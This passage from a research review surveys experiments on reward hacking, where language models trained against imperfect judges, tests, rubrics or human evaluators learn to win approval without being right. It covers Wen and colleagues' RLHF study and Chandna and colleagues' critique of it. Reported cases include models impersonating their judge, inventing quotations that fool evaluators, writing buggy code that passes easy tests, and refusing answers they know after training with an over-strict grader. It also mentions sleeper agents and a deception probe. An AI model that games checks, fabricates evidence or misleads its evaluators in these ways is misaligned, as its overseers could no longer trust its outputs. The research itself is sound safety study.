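The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. Zhou presents this limit as a falsifiable prediction and reports that every setting obeyed it, but it would hold even for a judge that decided at random, so the result is no evidence about why gaps arise. The limit does explain why the gap can be small even when the judge is poor. In the run with reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but few answers were wrong by then.

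The programming result suggests that low accuracy needn't be artificial, since Qwen3-1.7B reasoned freely there and still failed most problems. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested GSM8K with worked solutions and judges that stayed fixed. Wang used reinforcement learning to train models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of model and judge. Average accuracy rose by at most 3.7 points at any time in any combination. The judges' approval rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, four of which appear below.

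| Judge | Trained model | Accuracy | Approval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 29 → 98 points |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 8 → 31 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 14 → 25 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 5 → 17 points |

The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model had worked out each number correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer such errors. Across families, size did not reliably predict how often a judge accepted them, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did so far more often than the Qwen judge of the same size.

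As a control, Wang also trained both models with rewards for correctness instead of a judge's approval. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), which supports blaming the judge for that model's results. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so its accuracy may have stayed flat under the judges simply because 150 training steps were too few. Wang's judges also had to answer with a single yes or no, without reasoning first, which probably made them easier to fool.

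Judges shared blind spots less in Wang's experiments than in Zhou's. Wrong answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges partly fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, but those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it. Answers that fool a weak judge may exploit quirks that other judges don't share.

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind used a more capable model and harder problems. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the model being trained initially solved slightly fewer. Both could reason at length. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each answer, and the reward was the share in the model's favor.

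Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the truth. With correctness as the reward, accuracy reached 77.3%. Training with this judge therefore improved the model's mathematics somewhat before the model learned to exploit the judge, much as the proxies in the gold-model experiments helped at first.

The exploitation was also much cruder than an arithmetic slip. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

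Kenton and colleagues tried to fix this by also training the same model as a critic, which was rewarded when the judge rejected the answer. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7%, and accuracy held up for many more steps. The critic needed a limit of up to 150 words, because without one it learned to win almost every time by writing long critiques. The model began exploiting the judge sooner when the judge compared two answers instead of grading one.

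### Tests and rubrics as the reward

A single overall verdict leaves a judge a lot of room for error, and developers often prefer narrower checks. For code, these checks are usually a few tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied what happens when wrong programs can pass those tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, using the roughly three tests that come with each task as the reward. A second version trained on the same tasks with about 105 extra tests per task as the reward instead. Zhang ran each version five times and graded both on new tasks, using extra tests that neither had seen.

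The version with the weak tests received 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, but on new tasks it finished only 0.2 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 behind. Both versions had improved. In experiments with models from two other families, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters, the difference also stayed below the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

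The weak tests did reward bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and judged 48% to be truly wrong. Most of the rest failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The models were already writing the same kinds of wrong program before training.

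Zhang's explanation is that the training algorithm compares a group of programs for the same task and favors those with above-average reward. If a correct and an incorrect program both pass the tests, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the incorrect one. The passing programs were all incorrect in only about 12% of the groups that had any. Persuasive wording also can't make a program pass the tests, which may be why this result differs from those with model judges. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so a stronger model might still learn to look for gaps in the tests.

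Developers often score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions using rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers against the same rubrics, without affecting the reward.

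Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria since the last check that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Common errors included crediting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or were merely on the right topic.

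The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

Even a judge that applies a rubric well can reward worse answers, because the rubric leaves things out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, so adding material raised the score even when some of it was wrong.

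These comparisons have no answer key, so they measure only how much models disagree. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but its members may make the same errors. The team trained each configuration only once, which is a weakness given how much Zhou's Gemma runs varied.

Other rubric experiments use similar checks. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains from rubric training remained when two judges from other model families scored the systems without the rubric. The rubric-trained systems scored 0.755 and 0.762 in two settings, against 0.743 and 0.753 for versions without rubric training, gains of about 0.01. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to track the problem during training, by grading the model every 20 steps with both the training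 judge and a stronger judge from another family. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in the grader, so experimenters know in advance what the model could exploit.

### When the judge rejects right answers

A judge can also do harm by being too strict. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, in 814 runs, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about as many new ones for testing.

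The judges returned a probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance so raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. About 80% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions from PopQA, one of the question sets, were correct, so the gap between acceptance and accuracy there started at roughly −45 points.

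Training with the strict judge made Llama almost entirely stop answering questions about the capitals of former states. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of these capitals in a separate test set. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those questions, including the ones about the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, though it still named the capital of Kazakhstan. The training set had only 12 questions about former states' capitals that Llama answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct, and the threshold was above 98%.

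To test whether those few verdicts were responsible, the researchers copied another judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals it knew when none of the 12 were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all were. Strictness alone therefore caused some of the refusals, but the 12 verdicts caused most of them. In a more lenient version, where the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the same change raised refusals from 5% to 90%.

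In that lenient version, Llama said "I don't know" to only 6% to 8% of all test questions, whichever way the 12 verdicts went. Neither the overall abstention rate nor accuracy would have revealed the loss of nearly the whole category. The researchers also compared models trained by strict judges with models that abstained equally often but whose grader had rejected right answers at random. Both groups withheld about 26 answers they knew per 100 questions, but the judge-trained models concentrated their refusals on particular kinds of question.

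When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give, so training hadn't removed its ability to name them. Its refusals also split more sharply between former and present-day states than its judges' rejections did. One judge rejected 84% of the correct capitals that Llama gave for former states and 46% for present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals it had been able to name, but only 5% of the present-day ones.

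Combining judges again failed to help, because they doubted the same answers. A majority vote of five judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the models trained with it refused to name 85% to 95% of the capitals they had known. Refusals also spread to new questions asking which country something is in. On these, Llama models trained by strict judges declined to give 83% of the answers they had been sure of and right about, compared with 42% for models trained with equally strict random rejection and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

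In these experiments, the effect of wrongly accepted answers was much more confined to the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted its own trained model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. This seems to conflict with Zhou's results, where convincing errors appeared on new problems. The results probably differ because a model can reuse the style of a worked solution on new problems, but can't reuse a wrong answer about a capital city. Yue and Vance did find that form carries over. In all eight runs, training with a grader that favored long answers led to longer answers on new questions.

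Their alternative to a judge uses the model's own answers from before training. They drew 32 answers to each training question, and if at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across six combinations of model and question set, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of models trained on the real answer key. They refused only about 10% of the questions about capitals of former states that they could answer correctly. Like Zhou's commit-first check, the method relies on answers that a model produced before it was given the one it has to grade. It fails where the model is confidently wrong. In one combination, 29 of the 32 answers had to agree before the majority answer was as likely to be right as wrong, and with the cutoff of 20, the model answered too often. Finding the right cutoff requires a sample of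 questions with known answers.

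## What did the main study with human evaluators do and find?

Unlike the model judges in the experiments above, people can run a program or search a passage for a quotation. But they work slowly, and they may also accept a wrong answer because it reads well. Wen and colleagues published the best-known experiment with human judges at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They trained small language models with RLHF and had 45 people judge answers from before and after the training, which took about 150 hours in total. The evaluators accepted more answers after training, although hardly any more were correct.

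The team optimized the models against automatic rewards, not the evaluators' verdicts, so a model could fool the evaluators only if what it had learned from the reward also worked on people.

### The tasks and the starting models

The reading task used questions from QuALITY, each of which comes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words) and four possible answers. Wen and colleagues kept only the right answer and the most popular wrong one, so a model that guesses is right half the time. The model had to choose an answer and write an argument for it, but only the choice counted towards correctness.

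The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. The model wrote its solutions in Python, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The team first trained both models by imitation. For reading, they trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on 531 answers with arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions from APPS. They then applied proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF, with 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

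### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two rewards. The *task-specific* reward model had learned from 8,525 human judgments of answers to QuALITY questions, with arguments written by people or by GPT-4. The people who made those judgments had no time limit. The *general* reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter prompts, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Because visitors choose what to ask, these comparisons are closer to the broad preference data that developers use for chatbots.

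For programming, there weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model, so the team designed a substitute based on how evaluators behaved in a pilot study. The evaluators mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers or long strings. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. A test counted as simple if many of the starting model's programs could pass it.

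The team later found a correlation of 0.59 between this reward and the evaluators' actual verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63, so the two tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person did. Actual correctness predicted verdicts less well, at 0.49. These results support using the tests as a stand-in for human checking, but even a correlation of 0.63 leaves a lot of disagreement, and two evaluators can reach the same verdict for different reasons.

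### How people judged the answers

The 35 evaluators for the reading task came from the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The team had hired 45, given each 10 practice arguments, and dropped those who were often wrong, especially those who simply agreed with the model. The 10 programming evaluators were mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The team had started with 20 and removed those who submitted text that looked like ChatGPT's or wrote badly formed tests. The evaluators were therefore probably more careful than the anonymous visitors who vote on Chatbot Arena.

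In the reading task, evaluators saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Reading the passage alone would take around 15 minutes at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute, so they could only search it for support. In the programming task, evaluators had 10 minutes and could run the program on their own inputs. The interface blocked copying to stop them from pasting the code into ChatGPT. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limits or compare evaluators of different skill, so the study doesn't show how much extra time or expertise would have helped.

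Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and only ratings above 50% counted as approval. A rating of 50% ("unsure") therefore counted as a rejection, and an evaluator who moved from 50% to 75% on a wrong answer added a false positive.

The team paid for accuracy. A reading verdict earned $3 if it was right and $1.50 if it was wrong. For programming, the payments also depended on confidence:

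| Verdict on a program | Paid if right | Paid if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn that the stated confidence isn't a true probability. The payments encouraged evaluators to overstate their confidence, since someone with no idea whether a program works can expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting uncertainty.

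### Which questions they judged

The team chose 250 questions per task, made up of 200 that the two models both got right or both got wrong, in balanced numbers, and 50 that only one model got right. To estimate approval, correctness and the evaluation error rate for the whole test set, they weighted each verdict by how common its kind of question was. For example, if only one model was right on 40% of all questions, the 50 questions of that kind would make up 40% of the average, and each would count nearly three times as much as one of the other 200.

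They calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that both models got wrong, so that it couldn't rise just because the trained model failed on different questions. This restriction controls for more in the reading task, where each question has only two options. If both models are wrong, they have chosen the same wrong answer, so any difference in how often people accept it must come from the arguments or from chance. In the programming task, two wrong programs can contain quite different mistakes, which could also affect how often people accept them.

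If the balance was exact, about 100 questions remain for each false-positive rate, and the sample is small enough for noise to matter.

### Approval rose and correctness did not

| Task and reward | Approval | Correctness | Evaluation error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | little change | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | −1.8 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
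| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | little change | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, so the gap grew by 11.2 points. In the other two settings, the gap grew by about as much as approval did.

The increases of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's abstract are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted wrong answers 50% to 62% more often than before, depending on the setting.

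Even before the model was trained, evaluators on the reading task did little better than the 50% error rate expected from guessing. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than guessing, with an error rate of 58.5%. The two reading experiments started from the same model, but its false-positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, so such figures can differ by nearly 6 points without any change in the model. The likely reason is that each experiment used its own set of questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and perhaps different evaluators.

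The table also contains some information that Wen and colleagues don't discuss. Because the evaluation error rate is the sum of the two kinds of mistake and the gap is their difference, we can work out how much each kind changed:

change in wrong but accepted = (change in error rate + change in gap) / 2

change in right but rejected = (change in error rate − change in gap) / 2

For the general reward, this gives 9.3 points more wrong answers accepted and 1.9 points fewer right answers rejected. For programming, if correctness stayed exactly flat, all of the roughly 14 points of extra error came from accepting wrong programs. For the task-specific reward, on the same assumption, 10.8 points came from accepting wrong answers and 4.8 from rejecting right ones. About a third of the extra error in that setting therefore doesn't show up as higher approval, because rejecting right answers lowers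 approval and partly offsets the effect of accepting wrong ones. That is why this setting has the smallest rise in approval and the largest rise in error.

The evaluators' stated confidence also changed after training. Evaluators on the reading task more often gave wrong answers a confidence of 100%, while those on the programming task mostly moved to 75%. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming evaluators may have known the problems were hard and not wanted to declare a program free of bugs. Because of the payment scheme, the direction of these shifts is more informative than the exact levels.

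### Were a few evaluators, or lazy ones, responsible?

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models' answers to check whether a few gullible people had produced the averages. The error rate was higher after training for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. A paired t-test, which estimates how often differences this large would arise by chance if training had no effect on evaluators' errors, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming p-value is only just below the customary limit of 0.05 and is based on ten people.

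The evaluators' error rate rose with the trained models even though they tried at least as hard. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes for outputs from both before and after training. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

These checks concern the evaluators and don't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training. The comparison uses one trained model for each reward. When Zhou repeated a similar experiment five times with a model judge, two of the runs showed no inflation.

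### Training on correctness instead

To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also ran a true-reward control. They repeated the reinforcement learning, but rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing all the APPS tests. People then judged answers to 160 questions picked at random from the 250.

This time correctness went up, while approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The false-positive rate grew much less than under the original rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that their training procedure worked and that the models had learned to exploit human weaknesses because the original rewards were flawed.

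In this control, the programming evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. In reading, many evaluators chose "unsure" because the model's explanations were often unconvincing. We should expect this, since the reward depended only on which answer the model chose and not on how well it argued. Compared with the original runs, the reading control therefore both rewards correctness and removes any reward for a persuasive argument. It shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make wrong answers more convincing, but it doesn't test what would happen with a reward for arguments that are both persuasive and true.

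The control training made the models better at their tasks, but evaluators' approval barely reflected the improvement. A developer who chose between the two kinds of training based on approval would have picked the one that didn't improve task performance.

### How wrong answers became convincing in reading

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written explanations to see why they had changed their minds. Both the starting model and the trained one made up evidence, but the trained model did it better. One question was why a doctor could examine a character called Parks without becoming suspicious. The right answer was that Parks's species has almost the same anatomy as humans, but both models chose the other option, that his disguise was too good. The starting model invented a quote from the doctor that included the garbled sentence "You're a human being at all", and the evaluator rejected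 the argument. The trained model invented a fluent line about a healthy specimen, and the evaluator wrote that the evidence directly supported the answer.

In another case, both models wrongly claimed that redirecting funds to open-access journals would bring publishers more money. The starting model offered general reasoning. The trained model supplied two long quotations with named researchers, dates and sums such as $1.7 billion a year. Wen and colleagues classify these quotations as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the claim and mentioned the statistics as a reason. But the sums concern benefits to national economies, so even if they were accurate, they wouldn't show that publishers gain anything.

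The starting model sometimes defended one option and then drifted into defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments also tended to stay on one side, and their logical errors were harder to see. These are selected cases, and the team doesn't report how often each pattern occurred.

### A program that passes the tests people write

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The trained model's wrong programs sometimes passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. On one problem, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator despite passing only 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's program passed 58.3% and didn't fool the evaluator.

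In one of the paper's examples, people queue for cinema tickets that cost 25 rubles each, and each person has a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money and must serve them in order. The program has to print YES if the clerk can give everyone the right change and NO otherwise.

A correct solution keeps track of how many 25-ruble and 50-ruble notes the clerk holds. The trained model's program keeps only one count. It adds one for each customer who pays with a 25-ruble note and subtracts one for each customer who needs change, whether the clerk owes 25 rubles or 75. A few extra conditions look at the notes of the two previous customers. Following the printed code by hand gives these results:

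| Notes in the queue | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 50 | YES | YES |
| 50, 25 | NO | NO |
| 25, 50, 100 | NO | NO |
| 25, 25, 25, 100 | YES | YES |
| 25, 25, 50, 100 | YES | YES |
| 25, 25, 100 | NO | YES |
| 25, 25, 50, 25, 100 | YES | NO |

In the sixth queue, the clerk has 50 rubles and owes 75. The program's count is 2 when the third customer arrives, so it subtracts one and continues. In the last queue, the clerk could hand over a 50 and a 25, but the program prints NO because of the order in which the notes arrived. The program passed all five tests the evaluator wrote. The paper doesn't print those tests, but the first five queues in the table, which are separate examples, show how easily five sensible tests can miss both mistakes.

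The starting model's program for the same problem was also wrong, and evaluators caught it quickly. According to Wen and colleagues, the evaluators noticed that it looks up the two previous customers even at the start of the queue, where there are none, and expected it to crash. It doesn't crash, because position −1 in a Python list is the last item. Instead, it takes the first customer's change from the person at the back of the queue, so for the queue 50, 25 it prints YES when the answer is NO. The evaluators were right to reject the program, but they did so because of suspicious-looking lines, which the trained model's program didn't have.

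Wrong programs from the trained model were also harder to read. They had more branching paths and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that programmers divide their code into. Wen and colleagues think this led evaluators to rely less on following the logic and more on writing tests, where these programs did well.

They suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation that fits as well is that training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, evaluators also write easy tests, and a program that passes one set will often pass the other. Zhang's models did improve with about three ordinary tests per task, so having few tests doesn't necessarily prevent improvement. Picking the two easiest may have mattered more, because they reveal little about whether the rest of the program works.

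### Misleading by accident or by design

Wen and colleagues argue that earlier researchers mostly built misleading behavior into models on purpose and then assumed their findings would also apply to misleading behavior that arises by accident. They call the deliberate kind *intended sophistry* and the accidental kind *unintended sophistry*, and they claim to be the first to show the accidental kind with human evaluators.

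The researchers classify an experiment by whether its reward, training examples and prompts were all innocuous, meaning that nobody chose them to steer the model towards bad behavior. Each of their examples of intended sophistry fails at least one part of this test. For the human evaluation in their study of flattery, Sharma and colleagues prompted the model to deceive people subtly. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents" on examples of flawed code so that they would write such code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues designed their rewards to be exploitable.

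An experiment can also pass the test without misleading anyone. In a well-known case from 2016, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling and hitting the same targets over and over. Nobody intended that, but anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing.

"Unintended" describes the developers' intentions. The experiment compares answers and evaluators' verdicts with an answer key but doesn't test whether the model had any internal sign that an answer was wrong. A model can come to mislead people simply because training favored convincing arguments, whether or not they were true.

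A method that catches deliberately built deception may miss the accidental kind. Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They started from a method that compares the activity produced by a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and uses the difference to classify other text. An earlier study had found that this method scored 99.3% at identifying a sleeper agent's flawed programs, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues added a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model. This is good evidence that success on sleeper agents doesn't guarantee success elsewhere, though it doesn't show that no probe could work. A sleeper agent switches between two trained modes, which may leave a much clearer trace than an ordinary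 mistake in a program.

The three settings fit the "unintended" label to different degrees. The general reward has the best claim to it, since it came from public votes that nobody had collected with this experiment in mind. The programming reward is more debatable. The team chose the two easiest tests because they resembled the evaluators' weak spot, which makes the reward a reasonable model of human checking but means its main flaw was known in advance. The label also depends on how the training was done. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs made the setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. Wen and colleagues answered that "intentionality is a spectrum" in a reply printed with the longer version of that critique.

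## Does that result hold after the study's code was re-examined?

Chandna and colleagues originally planned to extend the study by replacing the human feedback with AI feedback. They began by re-running the published code for the reading task with the general reward, which was learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The first results matched the original, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave a single option, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. Chandna and colleagues hadn't known that the imitation-trained model Wen and colleagues released with their code already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

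A model that always picks the same letter is right about half the time if the right answers are spread evenly between A and B. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show that a model learned to persuade instead of answering correctly, since it may never have learned to choose between the options. Chandna and colleagues trained their own copies of the model, so the original, whose answers people judged, may have behaved differently. But its accuracy of about 50% is what always picking the same letter would produce.

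Chandna and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the code prepared the stories. They published their findings on the discussion forum LessWrong in December 2025 and later published a version in the blog-post track of ICLR 2026.

### What the models could see

The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average QuALITY passage. Llama-2-7B accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so the longer stories wouldn't have fit anyway, but that limit is 8.5 times the one in the code.

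To estimate how often the shortened story still contained the answer, Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o both versions of the story, the question and the two options. They asked whether the shortened version was enough to determine the right option. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions, which the team kept out of training. If a model answered every remaining validation question correctly and guessed on the others, its accuracy would be

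0.136 + 0.864 × 0.5 = 0.568

so even perfect reading would have gained only about 7 points over guessing.

These percentages depend on GPT-4o's judgment. With the full story, it chose the right option for 95% of training questions and 92% of validation questions. This shows that it could understand the stories, but not that it could tell when one had become too short. The instructions were also strict, requiring the shortened story to settle the question "unambiguously". A story that doesn't do so can still make one option more likely, so the real ceiling was probably somewhat higher than 57%.

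The reward models had even less information, because the code gave them none of the story. They scored each answer and its argument using only the question and the two options, and the task-specific reward model was also trained on examples without the story. A reward model without the story can favor fluent, consistent arguments, but it can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. For most questions, then, the answering model couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so training could reward little besides plausibility.

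Chandna and colleagues say the study's first author explained that human judges in earlier research on AI debate hadn't seen the full text of the story either. They object that those judges had other help, including debates between models and a tool that checked quotations against the text. Such a tool would have exposed the invented line about a healthy specimen that convinced one of the study's evaluators.

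They also complain that the paper never mentions these limits. That isn't quite right for the task-specific reward model, because an appendix table in Wen and colleagues' paper lists its inputs and the story isn't among them. But the table also omits the story from the answering model's inputs, even though the code gave that model the story's opening, so readers couldn't know how literally to take the table. The abstract describes the procedure as "a standard RLHF pipeline".

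### The repaired run

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general-reward version of the reading task. They gave the whole story to both the answering model and the reward model, which required replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that accepts 128,000 tokens. They also had the answering model reason before it answered. The original model gave its answer before arguing for it, so the argument couldn't help it choose.

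Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it went from about 52% to about 50%. The reward rose too, and by the end the model chose A and B about equally often.

Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format. The training curve starts at 36%, which is worse than guessing, and dips early on, when many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. But learning to finish its responses would only bring a guessing model back to about 50%, so it can't explain the rest of the gain.

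Besides restoring the story, the repair gave the reward model a new prompt, with instructions to judge whether the answer is correct and to reserve high scores for correct answers with correct arguments. The prompt also describes a check that marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story exactly. The run therefore shows what training can achieve with a well-informed grader that looks for correctness, which is more than many human raters can offer. Each run took about three days on eight data-center chips, and Chandna and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs.

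### Taking the story away again

Because the repaired run changed several things at once, the team added another run. It kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model that had no access to the story.

| Run (general reward) | Answering model | Story | Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Llama-2-7B, answers first | Cut short; none for the reward model | Rose | About 52% → 50% |
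| Reproduction | Llama-2-7B, answers first | Cut short; none for the reward model | Rose | Fell slightly |
| Repaired | Llama-3.1-8B, reasons first | Complete for both | Rose | 49% → 72% |
| Story removed again | Llama-3.1-8B, reasons first | Cut short; none for the reward model | Rose | Little better than guessing |

The last two runs differ only in whether the models could read the story, so access to it accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. It's unclear which model's access mattered, because the final run removed the story from both. Nobody tested giving the answering model the full story and the reward model none of it. That combination would be the most informative about ordinary training, where a model can often read a long document that its raters have no time to check.

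The final run also doesn't explain why accuracy fell in the original. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and the final run had none by that definition, even though both faults were back. Either the older model or the older prompts must have contributed to the fall, unless a change of about two points was chance. The team reasonably concludes that the original result is fragile in either case. But they also write in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the two faults, which their final run contradicts.

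Their definition is also narrower than the gap between approval and correctness. The reward rose while accuracy stayed near 50%, which resembles two of the three settings in the original study, where approval rose and correctness hardly changed. Human evaluators might have accepted more wrong answers from this model too, but none judged its answers.

### Shortened programs

In the programming task, the study's code allowed 384 tokens for the problem and another 384 for the program. Chandna and colleagues estimate that this cut off 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions (they give both figures), and some reference solutions were also too long. They suggest that the model may have learned to write denser code to stay within the limit, which could be why its programs were harder for people to read. They didn't retrain the programming model to test this.

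The damage is probably smaller in the programming task than in the reading task. The model received about two-thirds of the problems in full, and the reward came from running each program on two real tests, so it always carried some information about correctness. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the programming effect. However, the statistical evidence is weakest for this task.

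### The reply from Wen and colleagues

In a reply printed with the LessWrong version, Wen and colleagues describe their experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a particular flaw to study its effects. They write that they intended the flaws in the rewards but not the deception. If any exploitable reward made an experiment intentional, training on ordinary human preferences would count as intentional too.

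The point about the word "intentional" is fair, and it is why they treat intention as a matter of degree. It fits less well with the paper's claim to "standard, innocuous practices", which would lead readers to expect flaws that ordinary preference data already contain.

They defend leaving the story out of the reward model's input as a realistic limit on human supervision, because people in a hurry can't check every answer against a long document. The limit is real, since their own evaluators didn't have time to read the whole passage. But those evaluators could search it for a quotation and the reward model couldn't, so it was a poorer judge of evidence than the people it was supposed to stand in for.

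The argument about hurried people also doesn't apply to the answering model, which had to choose an answer without reading most of the story. Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in reinforcement-learning software and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. That may well be true, but it doesn't make it normal to train a model mostly on questions it can't answer. A company that did so by accident might still end up with a similarly misleading model. Wen and colleagues think it is worth studying how such training details affect whether people are deceived.

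### Could the original model have learned to be right?

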